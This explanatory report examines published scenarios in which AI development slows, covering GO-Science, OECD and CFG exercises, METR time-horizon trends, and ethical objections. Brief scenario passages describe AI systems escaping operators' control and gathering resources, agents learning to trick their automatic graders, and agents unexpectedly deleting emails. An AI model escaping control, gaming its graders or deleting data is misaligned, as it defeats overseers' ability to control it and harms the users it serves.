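# Future scenarios in which ethical concern and cost slow AI development

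## What is a slow-AI scenario, and slower than what?

A slow-AI scenario describes a possible future in which artificial intelligence advances more slowly than people expected when the scenario was written. Governments, research institutes and forecasters write these scenarios, usually alongside faster ones, so that a ministry or company can check whether its plans hold up in both. In some of these futures, researchers run out of methods that work. In others, they know how to continue but don't, because people object to what AI does or nobody will pay for the next step.

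The systems in question are mostly large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies train these models by running enormous amounts of text, code and images through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Compute* is the computing power used to train, test and run models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres and is very expensive. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a model at the frontier can fall well behind it within months.

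### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A *scenario* here is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test plans and do not offer as a prediction. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK's Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely any of its five futures is, and it expects the real one to mix elements of several.

A forecaster, by contrast, commits to a date or a probability, and events can prove the forecaster wrong. Cotra (2026) describes such a case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 14 January she predicted how long a software task the best AI would be able to finish about half the time by the end of the year, measured in the hours a human engineer would need. Her middle guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later a new model, Anthropic's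 Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached roughly 12 hours on this measure, up from about five for its predecessor, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. A scenario can't be scored this way, and it can be useful even if it doesn't happen, because a ministry that rehearses it may still learn where its plans are weak.

Forecasts also commonly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. The 2027 date therefore doesn't account for the chance of such a slowdown.

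A recommendation is a claim about what people ought to do. One person can describe a world with a moratorium (a temporary legal halt, for example on training larger models), another can estimate how likely it is to pass, and a third can campaign for it. Someone who thinks a moratorium is both unlikely and unwise can still write a useful scenario about it, because government officials would have to deal with the consequences if it passed.

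### Choosing a baseline

A scenario is slow only relative to a *baseline*, the forecast or trend it is compared with. GO-Science uses the trends of mid-2026. Much of the argument about such trends relies on one measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate (unless the writer gives another rate). Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Cotra's forecast was of time horizons.

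The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

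The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and a model that succeeds is typically several times faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the model's chances on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

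*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that, as of 20 November 2026, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months, so at this pace it grows about tenfold in a year. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, which gives a bit more than a threefold rise in a year. A return to the seven-month pace would be a sharp slowdown by the standard of November 2026, but each year models would still take on tasks about three times as long as the year before.

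Even the trend depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The November estimate is about 110 days, which could be called a mild slowdown compared with the trend since 2024 or a surge compared with the trend since 2019. The November estimate rests partly on different tasks, so the gap between 89 and 110 days may mean very little, but the gap between 196 and 89 days is harder to dismiss because it comes almost entirely from the choice of starting year.

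A future can look slow from 2026 and fast from 2023. In Slow Burn, one of the GO-Science futures in which progress slows, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. In March 2023 the best public model was GPT-4, which METR gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, that horizon would reach 27 hours in December 2027. Models got there about thirteen months early. If progress now slowed by almost half, to the long-run pace, AI would stay thirteen months ahead of that projection. Even if progress stopped completely, the projection wouldn't catch up until the end of 2027.

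That arithmetic is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. METR also published the long-run trend only in 2025, so nobody could have drawn the line in 2023. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so AI has probably improved somewhat less since 2023 than the number of doublings suggests.

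A baseline stated as a doubling time is safer than one stated in hours, because METR's doubling times are less sensitive to errors in measuring how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about these human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that human times in the newest task set are mostly estimates. The "work week" in that headline is also loose, since 27 hours is under three and a half working days.

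The baseline may itself be speeding up. In 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses their report. METR staff estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the gain. Anthropic redacted much of the underlying evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. If the estimate is about right, halving the pace of late 2026 would only bring back the pace of 2024 and 2025.

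### Development and adoption

*Development* means making AI systems more capable, and *adoption* means putting them to use. Writers often use "AI progress" for both, which makes it hard to say what a given constraint would slow.

AI's test results and its usefulness at real work differ even when nobody is slowing development. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how AI performs at real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate,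 the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that Naam's internal figures are about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

Naam takes this as a reason to distrust the fast forecasts. It is also a reason not to blame ethical concern or cost whenever AI use lags behind benchmark results. Some lag is normal, because ordinary work is messier than a test and draws on things a newcomer doesn't know. To work out how much public opposition delayed the use of AI in hospitals, for example, an analyst would first have to estimate how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

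Ethical concern and cost can each slow either the development of AI or its adoption. A law passed on ethical grounds against training models above a certain size slows development, while a hospital that refuses on the same grounds to let a model triage its patients slows only adoption. Cost slows development when investors decline to fund the next data centre, and adoption when a firm finds that AI costs more than it saves. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, ethical concern affects adoption almost entirely. Public opposition deters some organisations from using AI, particularly in the sensitive areas of healthcare, education and criminal justice, while shortages of compute and data and the limits of current designs slow progress in capability.

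Customers' payments help fund development, so weak adoption can slow development a few years later. Development has a weaker effect on adoption. GO-Science expects that even after a marked slowdown in development, companies would keep finding new ways to build existing systems into products. It also warns that high capability could coexist with low adoption if legal, organisational or cultural barriers remain.

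### Three causes of slowing

AI development could slow because of a technical limit, cost or restraint. With a technical limit, nobody knows how to make the next system better, because current designs have stopped improving or the useful data has run out. With cost, developers know how but cannot or will not pay. With restraint, they know how and could pay, but hold back because a law forbids it, the public objects or they think it wrong. One way to tell these causes apart is by what would speed development up again. A new idea could overcome a technical limit, and more money or cheaper chips could solve a cost problem, but more money or cheaper chips would not lift a ban.

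In practice, these causes overlap. A safety rule that requires months of testing is a form of restraint, but it also raises developers' costs. A chip shortage starts as a physical limit and then raises prices. Slow Burn combines compute limits, design limits, scarce data, a market correction and public opposition, so readers can't tell how much delay the opposition alone would have caused. The rest of this report covers ethical concern and cost, and discusses technical limits only where a scenario combines them with the other two.

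The best-known slowdowns in the field's history, the *AI winters* of roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, came after researchers had promised too much, and had little to do with ethics. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, assessing the field for the British Parliament, concluded that it had failed to reach its grand aims, and British AI research shrank to a few universities. In the United States the military's research agency, DARPA, had begun to insist on projects with identifiable uses. In 1974 it cancelled a contract worth three million dollars a year after the speech-recognition system it had paid for turned out to understand only words in a particular order. The second winter began in 1987, when the half-billion-dollar market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work. Companies then found that their expert systems, programs built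 from specialists' rules, cost too much to maintain. Cost therefore played a part, but mostly as the reason customers gave up on a technology that had already disappointed them. The first winter may not even have slowed research. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that membership of the main American professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, while the field's largest funders were pulling out.

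## Which scenario exercises describe slower AI, and how were they built?

GO-Science, the OECD (a forum of mostly wealthy countries) and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, have each published scenarios in which AI slows before 2030. GO-Science developed one set in 2023 and another in 2026, and it describes its procedure in enough detail to show how it reduced a long list of unknowns to a few scenarios. That procedure left rather little room in the scenarios for ethical concern and cost.

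### From 27 factors to five scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government made public only in April 2025, describes four stages of work. GO-Science did the first round quickly because it wanted results in time for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government departments.

The first step was to list 27 factors that might shape AI by 2030 and group them into five *critical uncertainties*, meaning factors that strongly affect the outcome and whose course nobody knows. They are how capable AI is, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

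GO-Science then gave each of the five factors two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. One capability outcome, for instance, is systems that answer requests under human oversight, and the other is an early general intelligence that sets its own goals and acts in the physical world. For cooperation, countries either withhold resources and regulate in different directions or share resources and align their rules. GO-Science concedes that two outcomes per factor is unrealistically crude, but it needed a short list to work with.

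Five factors with two values each can combine in 2^5 = 32 ways. GO-Science used *morphological analysis* to reduce that number. In this method, analysts list the possible values of several factors, combine them and remove the combinations that contradict themselves. They compare values two at a time, asking, for example, whether open access to powerful models could go together with high safety. Five factors make ten pairs of factors, each with four possible pairings of values, so there are 40 judgements to make. Rejecting one pairing removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can each take either value.

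Checking pairings instead of full combinations saves no work for five two-valued factors, which have 40 pairings but only 32 combinations. It does save work on larger problems. Nine two-valued factors have 144 pairings and 512 combinations, and six factors with five values each have 375 pairings and 15,625 combinations.

Thirteen of the 32 combinations survived. The experts then voted, which helped GO-Science choose five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". This is a sensible way to choose material for testing policies, but a combination that most of the experts thought likely could be dropped for a stranger one. Finally, GO-Science wrote a full narrative for each scenario and restored some of the detail it had removed, which is why the published scores run from 1 to 5.

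GO-Science gave neither ethical concern nor cost its own axis. Public sentiment was one of seven factors it grouped under the use axis. At the low end of that axis, companies make few attractive products and ignore what people want, which contributes to a bad public mood. Because the mood results mostly from poor products, a future in which people reject AI that works well has no obvious place on the axis. Investment was one of seven factors under the ownership and access axis, which runs from a few large firms spending heavily on each model to many small developers spending less. If models became much more expensive, a scenario would move towards the concentrated end, but the axis would not show any slowdown.

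### AI Disappoints

The slow-AI scenario in the 2023 set was "AI Disappoints". GO-Science scored it 1 for both capability and access, 4 for safety, 2 for use and 3 for global cooperation.

In this scenario, developers can't stop their systems making mistakes, good training data is scarce, and several high-profile products are delayed in 2025. Investors pull out so quickly that they cause a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups fail, and the money moves to fusion energy and quantum computing. Businesses that do want AI find that their data isn't in a usable form and their staff lack the skills to fix it. News of biased decisions keeps the public unenthusiastic about AI, and some companies don't mention that their products contain it in case that hurts sales. By 2030 semi-autonomous agents exist, but only organisations that have overcome the practical obstacles use them.

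Ethical concern does very little to slow AI in this scenario. Cases of misuse lead to public calls for regulation, but the narrative contains no new UK law. Funding matters more, but only later. GO-Science asks whether slower development might reduce investment, which would slow development further, and many researchers in the story think the technical problems could be fixed if the funding were still there. A technical limit therefore explains the slowdown in 2025, and a lack of investment could explain why it continues in 2029.

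### Slow Burn and the 2026 revision

When GO-Science revised the scenarios in June 2026, it kept most of the framework. It separated how widely people use AI from how many lose work to it, which brought the number of critical uncertainties to six. It moved constraints such as compute and data from ownership to capability. It also scored each factor on a five-point scale from the start and rewrote all the evidence.

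GO-Science rewrote old scenarios to make four of the five new ones, rather than starting again from the thousands of combinations that such a scale allows. It added a new fifth scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn. Open Frontier, which also has slower progress, was developed from a 2023 scenario called AI "Wild West", whose capability score GO-Science cut from 3 to 1.

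| Factor | AI Disappoints (2023) | Slow Burn (2026) | Open Frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Access to models | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Safety or security | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Use or adoption | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | not scored | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 3 | 2 |

GO-Science scores Slow Burn's access inconsistently, giving it a 3 in the narrative and a 2 in an annex that compares the old and new sets. The three 1s for capability also have different meanings. In the 2026 set, a 1 for capability still means AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. GO-Science regards Slow Burn's adoption as the lowest plausible level for 2030. The scale therefore has no score low enough for a complete halt in development, or for a boycott that left fewer people using AI than today.

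In Slow Burn, progress in AI capability slows after 2028 because of constraints on compute, limits to current designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work. Problems with social acceptance, reliability and legal liability, along with the difficulty of reorganising work, hold back adoption. GO-Science states that compute does not. Populist parties campaign against AI. Agents occasionally surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, and firms often refuse to give them much access or autonomy. The scenario's economic assumptions are that AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century and that only a small proportion of firms have integrated it successfully.

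In Slow Burn, the effect of cost on the slowdown is as hard to isolate as that of public opposition. A market correction arrives in 2028, in the same period as the technical slowdown. Credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, but the large technology companies survive. Afterwards, the leading developers put more effort into infrastructure and turning existing models into products than into better software. This shift seems likely to slow gains in capability, but GO-Science discusses the correction under access and does not list it among the things that slowed progress.

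### What the rule against UK government action leaves out

None of the GO-Science scenarios includes new UK government policy, because a ministry that wants to know whether a proposed law would help needs a scenario in which nobody has passed it yet. GO-Science acknowledged in 2023 that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030.

For a study of ethical concern, though, the rule removes the main way that concern could take effect in Britain. People who object to AI can refuse to use it, embarrass companies that do, or vote for politicians who will restrict it. In Slow Burn they do all three, but the populist parties never get to legislate. Britain introduces no moratorium on data centres, no new limit on automated decisions about welfare or sentencing, and no law that makes developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause. Liability under existing law still deters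 some firms. GO-Science acknowledges that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention, but notes that such intervention is out of scope.

Public anger also appears in the faster scenarios. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests, populist parties campaign against AI, and AI has become the decisive political issue, yet adoption scores 5. Take-Off also has mass protests, with adoption at 4 and capability at 5. GO-Science says that in all five scenarios, neither regulation nor a public backlash has prevented the events described. Public anger therefore does little to change the pace of development in any of the scenarios, slow or fast. The exercise assumes this, so it should not be cited as a finding that protest doesn't work.

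The rule covers only the UK. Other governments act across the five scenarios, through measures such as trade controls on AI inputs in Slow Burn and shared safety standards among allies in Augmented Growth. But none of the scenarios depends on a country or group of countries deciding that AI should develop more slowly.

### Open Frontier, Plateau and the OECD's scenarios

Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn, and GO-Science describes AI's abilities in the two futures in almost the same words. But in Open Frontier, AI progress slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains after 2028 and makes chips scarce. The consequences also differ. Models that anyone can download and run have nearly caught up with the best private ones, businesses adapt them cheaply, and AI spreads about as fast as the internet did in the early 2000s. Offence in cybersecurity generally outpaces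 defence, and some AI systems escape their operators' control and gather resources.

In this scenario, compute for cutting-edge work is scarce and becomes more expensive, while AI that is good enough for most purposes becomes cheaper. Customers like AI well enough but don't need the expensive models, so the leading developers lose business to cheaper ones. Their valuations fall in 2028, which sets off a wider market correction.

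Plateau is one of the scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, which has not been updated since April 2025. In it, AI developers run out of high-quality text to train on, and their attempts to manufacture more are costly and ineffective. They train agents by trial and error against automatic graders, but the agents learn to trick the graders. Meanwhile, a trade war raises the cost of building American data centres, a recession looms, and investors lose interest in ever-larger projects. By late 2026, progress has largely flattened. In early 2027, the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, stakes everything on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used.

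CFG gives the story two endings, and AI development is slow throughout only in the first, A Bright Winter. There the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 people regard AI as just another tool. In the second, Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and criminals use altered copies for automated hacking. Protests break out in major capitals, and the United States, the EU and China respond by banning the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bans come after the damage, and companies go on developing more powerful closed models.

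*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper published in February 2026, combines a literature review, expert interviews, standard foresight techniques and extrapolated trends. It describes four classes of future, two of them slow. In Progress Stalls, the most capable systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. In Progress Slows, they improve, but by less each year. Both happen mainly for technical reasons, as current methods reach a hard limit or gradually yield smaller gains. The paper adds that either future could also arise if investment fell, if public caution held back adoption and development, or if policy did so, deliberately or by accident.

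| Scenario | What slows AI | When | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (GO-Science) | Limits on compute, design and data; social acceptance, liability and reliability hold back use | After 2028 | By 2030 AI writes nearly all code but is weak at open-ended work and original insight |
| Open Frontier (GO-Science) | Conflict disrupts chip supply | After 2028 | Much the same capability as Slow Burn, with wider use and more harm |
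| Plateau, A Bright Winter ending (CFG) | Shortage of data, unreliable agents, funding dries up | From late 2026, confirmed in 2027 | By 2029 useful specialised tools, many running on phones and laptops; general agents only slightly better |
| Progress Stalls (Hobbs and colleagues) | Hard technical limits; or a collapse in investment, public caution or policy | Soon after 2025 | In mid-2030, software tasks of about 4 hours at 50% success |
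| Progress Slows (Hobbs and colleagues) | Diminishing returns; or weaker investment, public caution or policy | Gradually after 2025 | In mid-2030, software tasks of about 2 days at 50% success |

The OECD figures are time horizons, and the slower scenarios are sensitive to their assumptions. In Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, they assume that each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take d × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3 months. If d is seven, the roughly 57 months from October 2025 to mid-2030 allow about 4.7 doublings, compared with 8.1 at a steady pace. Starting from two hours, the horizon reaches about 52 hours on the slowed trend and about 565 hours on the steady trend.

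The final horizons for these cases are given as two days and 24 days, so a day must mean 24 hours, and "2 days" is closer to six or seven working days of human effort. A seemingly moderate slowdown in each doubling cuts the final horizon to about a twelfth. Even so, Progress Slows leaves AI well ahead of where it stood in 2025, while models had already passed the four-hour horizon in Progress Stalls by February 2026.

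The OECD also scores AI against human ability on nine scales, where 5 is roughly human level. None of the scores change in the Progress Stalls scenario. In Progress Slows, four rise by one point (language, social interaction, problem solving, and a system's ability to check its own reasoning), while physical manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at 2.

In AI Disappoints, Plateau and the main version of Progress Slows, investors leave largely because the technology has already fallen short of their expectations, though Plateau adds a trade war and a weak economy. None of these scenarios begins with AI that keeps improving while each improvement becomes too expensive. Open Frontier comes closest, because the developers of the strongest models lose value to cheaper rivals. Ethical objections do not slow development itself in any of the main storylines. Hobbs and colleagues mention the possibility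 in half a sentence but do not work out what such a future would look like.

### Why backlash and recession dropped off the list

CFG's team also used morphological analysis, starting with 25 factors. These included a global economic crisis and public backlash, which the team defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely.

CFG kept nine factors and dropped both backlash and recession. It wanted the factors to be as independent of each other as possible, so it excluded those it considered too far "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly because they cause something else on the list. A backlash makes it more likely that companies stop building larger models and that countries sign a safety agreement, and a recession makes it harder to raise money. CFG kept the safety agreement as a core factor, defined as a binding limit on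 AI development backed by at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. Its Diplomacy scenario, which belongs with arms control, uses this factor.

CFG's reasoning holds if backlash matters only because it leads to a treaty, since counting both would then count the same thing twice. But backlash can also slow AI without a treaty, through local refusals to host data centres, lawsuits, or hospitals refusing to buy it. By keeping the treaty and dropping the backlash, CFG kept the form of restraint that needs the most international agreement. The definition also sets a very high bar. A country where 40% of voters wanted AI stopped would score zero, despite having a serious political conflict.

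CFG started with nine yes-or-no factors, which gave 512 combinations. It compared the factors in pairs and threes and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Some were contradictory. For example, one developer can't be a year ahead of every competitor if the best American company is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, unless the two countries are working together. CFG also left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It says it did this because it thought futures with misuse would be more useful to policymakers, not because the excluded futures were unlikely.

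CFG excluded scenarios in which the United States and China enter an AI arms race before AI is greatly speeding up AI research, because it thought governments would have too little reason to treat AI as a national security priority. So in Plateau, talk of an arms race fades. GO-Science made the opposite judgement. Strategic competition continues in Slow Burn, and in Open Frontier the world splits into American and Chinese spheres while AI transforms warfare. If CFG is right, there is much less need for arms control in a slower future. GO-Science's view seems more plausible, because governments can race over what they expect AI to become, and cheap, moderately capable AI already has military uses.

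### An illustration with three factors

A small example shows what happens when ethical concern and cost do get axes of their own. It is an illustration only and comes from none of the published exercises. It uses three factors with two values each:

- Objection is strong or weak. It covers ethical opposition from voters, professions and officials to developing or using AI.
- Cost is rising or falling. It means what developers must pay for the next improvement in capability, and leaves aside what customers pay to use existing models.
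- Cooperation is high or low. When it is high, the leading AI countries agree on common rules and let each other check compliance.

Three factors with two values each give 2^3 = 8 combinations and 12 pairings to test, and none of the pairings is impossible. The most doubtful is weak objection with high cooperation, since governments rarely accept inspections to prevent something that hardly anyone minds. But governments might still fear war or a serious accident even when their voters are content. Strong objection with falling cost is also doubtful, because safety tests and planning disputes cost money, but better algorithms could save more than the objectors add to the cost.

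| Objection, cost, cooperation | Does it hold together? | Does AI slow? | Where privacy standards and arms control enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, rising, high | Yes | Development and adoption both slow | Shared privacy rules limit uses; a treaty limits large training runs that few could afford anyway |
| Strong, rising, low | Yes | Mostly, except where a state pays regardless of price | Privacy rules in individual countries; no arms control |
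| Strong, falling, high | Yes, but breaking the agreement gets cheaper every year | Yes, for as long as the agreement lasts | Both; the pace of development depends on arms control |
| Strong, falling, low | Yes | Adoption slows in some countries; development continues | Privacy rules in individual countries; no arms control |
| Weak, rising, high | Yes, if governments fear war or accidents | Yes, unless governments share the bill | Arms control for security reasons; little demand for privacy rules |
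| Weak, rising, low | Yes | Yes, for lack of money | Neither has much of a part |
| Weak, falling, high | Yes, if governments fear war or accidents | Only if the agreement itself sets limits | Arms control for security reasons |
| Weak, falling, low | Yes | No | Neither has much of a part |

When cost is rising, development tends to slow regardless of objection and cooperation. When cost is falling, objection slows development only if countries also cooperate, because otherwise the work continues wherever people object to it least. A country with a large market can pass a privacy law alone and apply it to every company that sells there, but for arms control it would need a rival's consent to inspect the rival's data centres.

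This all depends on how the example defines its terms. If "high cooperation" meant an agreement to limit AI on ethical grounds, the two combinations of weak objection and high cooperation would be contradictory, leaving six combinations. The coarse values also leave out much detail. For example, Slow Burn has considerable public opposition and a cooperation score of 3, so it falls somewhere between two rows of the table.

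### Axes, experts and missing probabilities

The choice of axes therefore strongly influences how much ethical concern can slow AI in the scenarios. GO-Science included public feeling under use, and CFG classed it as a cause of other things. Both decisions were defensible, but they produced sets of scenarios in which objection hardly affects how fast AI develops. The scarcity of published scenarios in which ethical concern slows AI mostly reflects the analysts' categories, so it is weak evidence that such concern would have little effect.

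The experts behind the three exercises were also not chosen independently. Hobbs and Docherty, who led the drafting of the OECD paper, also contributed to CFG's scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, advised both CFG and GO-Science. CFG took the British exercise as support for its choice of method, and GO-Science's 2026 description of slowed AI closely resembles the one the OECD had published four months earlier. Their agreement that a slowdown is plausible is therefore weaker evidence than the same view reached by three separate groups.

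CFG and GO-Science differed on whether to involve people from industry. CFG kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group of 20 to stay independent of commercial interests, while GO-Science's outside contributors in 2026 included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Industry experts know more about what the next model will cost, but they may be slower to imagine the public refusing it. In 2023 GO-Science commissioned a small study of public opinion, in which participants ranked safety above capability. But the researchers showed them five finished scenarios, so the people whose objections might slow AI had no say in which futures the scenarios covered.

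None of the three exercises gives probabilities. Two of GO-Science's five futures are slow, as are two of the OECD's four, but these proportions are not estimates of how likely a slowdown is. Assigning probabilities would be hard. Eight combinations require seven separate estimates, because the eighth follows from the rest. GO-Science's original 32 combinations would require 31, and CFG's 512 would require 511. If the factors were independent, five estimates would be enough for GO-Science and nine for CFG, but objection, cost and cooperation plainly affect one another.

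In a survey for *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) asked specialists in the public and private sectors to classify possible AI developments by likelihood and impact. Unlike a vote for the most interesting scenarios, such ratings show where experts are confident and where they are guessing. But they are still opinions, and rating developments individually doesn't show how likely several are to happen together.

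Because the scenarios have no assigned probabilities, users judge for themselves which are likely. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its planning, it treated highly capable AI as a given and used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, leaving out both slow futures. The capabilities that the OECD's experts expected AI to have in 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues.

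## How can ethical objections slow AI development?

Scenario writers have given ethical objections very little influence over the pace of AI, so the best evidence of what objections can do comes from real disputes, most of them in 2026. An objection slows development only when somebody acts on it, for instance by dropping a project, resigning or refusing a building permit. Some of these actions end a piece of research, but many only move the work to another company or state, or limit how people may use the results.

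### What people object to

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists ten kinds of ethical reason for not building an AI system. Most concern harm to people, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation and lost jobs. These objections usually apply to one use of AI at a time. Someone who opposes software that judges job applicants by their faces may not object to a model that proves theorems, and withdrawing the software settles the complaint. The objection about lost jobs is an exception. Each gain in capability lets machines do more kinds of work, so people who fear for their jobs have a reason to oppose further development as well as particular products.

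People who worry about catastrophe object to development itself. They fear that a very capable system could escape its operators' control or help someone kill many people, and that either could begin inside the company before the model is released. Withdrawing a product therefore wouldn't satisfy them. Moving the work abroad wouldn't either, because a large enough disaster would reach everyone.

Data centres attract different complaints. American voters worry about the water and electricity they use, the land they cover, the noise of their cooling systems and generators, and the strain on local grids, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Almost any large industrial site would raise some of these worries. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys local moratoriums on data centres alongside those on renewable energy and battery storage,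 and a council that paused all three would be unlikely to be objecting to AI itself. But people who fear that AI threatens their jobs or humanity can join a campaign about water and noise, because it targets a decision their own council has the power to make.

A less familiar objection is that developers might create systems that can suffer. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, start from the view that a being matters morally if it can suffer, which requires consciousness. They describe four possible futures, depending on whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. They judge the worst to be the one in which AI is conscious and people deny it, since people could then inflict suffering on an enormous scale without knowing. The next worst is the one in which people wrongly believe that AI is conscious, because they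 might sacrifice the interests of humans and animals for machines that feel nothing. Nobody has a reliable test to tell which of these futures has arrived. Fernandez and colleagues think the systems of 2024 were probably not conscious, but they conclude that nobody should deliberately try to build conscious AI until the risks and benefits are much clearer.

This argument holds only if machines can be conscious. Some philosophers and scientists think only living things can be, in which case there would be nothing to protect. Others see reasons to build conscious AI, because it might be more capable, or might understand human values better and so be safer. Fernandez and colleagues reply that neither benefit is certain.

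Even if everyone accepted the recommendation against deliberately trying to create conscious AI, it would stop only a small branch of research, because companies mostly want capability. The ethical objection would matter far more if consciousness turned out to be a by-product of capability. Then the only sure way to avoid creating it would be to stop making systems more capable, which a ban on deliberate attempts would not achieve. A ban could also lead developers to continue the work in secret. Fernandez and colleagues cite the researcher Rufin VanRullen, who wants public funding for research on AI consciousness because he worries about it happening first in private. They add that private developers might hide the evidence to avoid regulation. So far the objection has had almost no political influence. Fernandez and colleagues could not name any political party or ethics committee that was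 taking up the cause of conscious AI.

### Projects that developers abandon

An ethical objection takes effect most directly when the developer accepts it and stops. Chappidi and Singh asked how often developers stop for this reason compared with others. They reviewed about 160 academic papers, news articles, and industry and campaign documents, and sorted the reasons for stopping into six groups. Then they looked for real cases in two places.

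One source was the AIAAIC repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Searching its records of organisations' responses for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal" produced 143 entries. Removing those that didn't involve AI, or where the system had only changed or had come back, left 91. The other source was an anonymous survey of people who work on AI systems. Its 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, plus five that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't.

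| Reason | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff, campaigners and others | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Technical trouble during development | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

A case can have several reasons. These counts come from Chappidi and Singh's summary table. Their text also gives the figure of 81, but its counts differ somewhat for four of the six groups.

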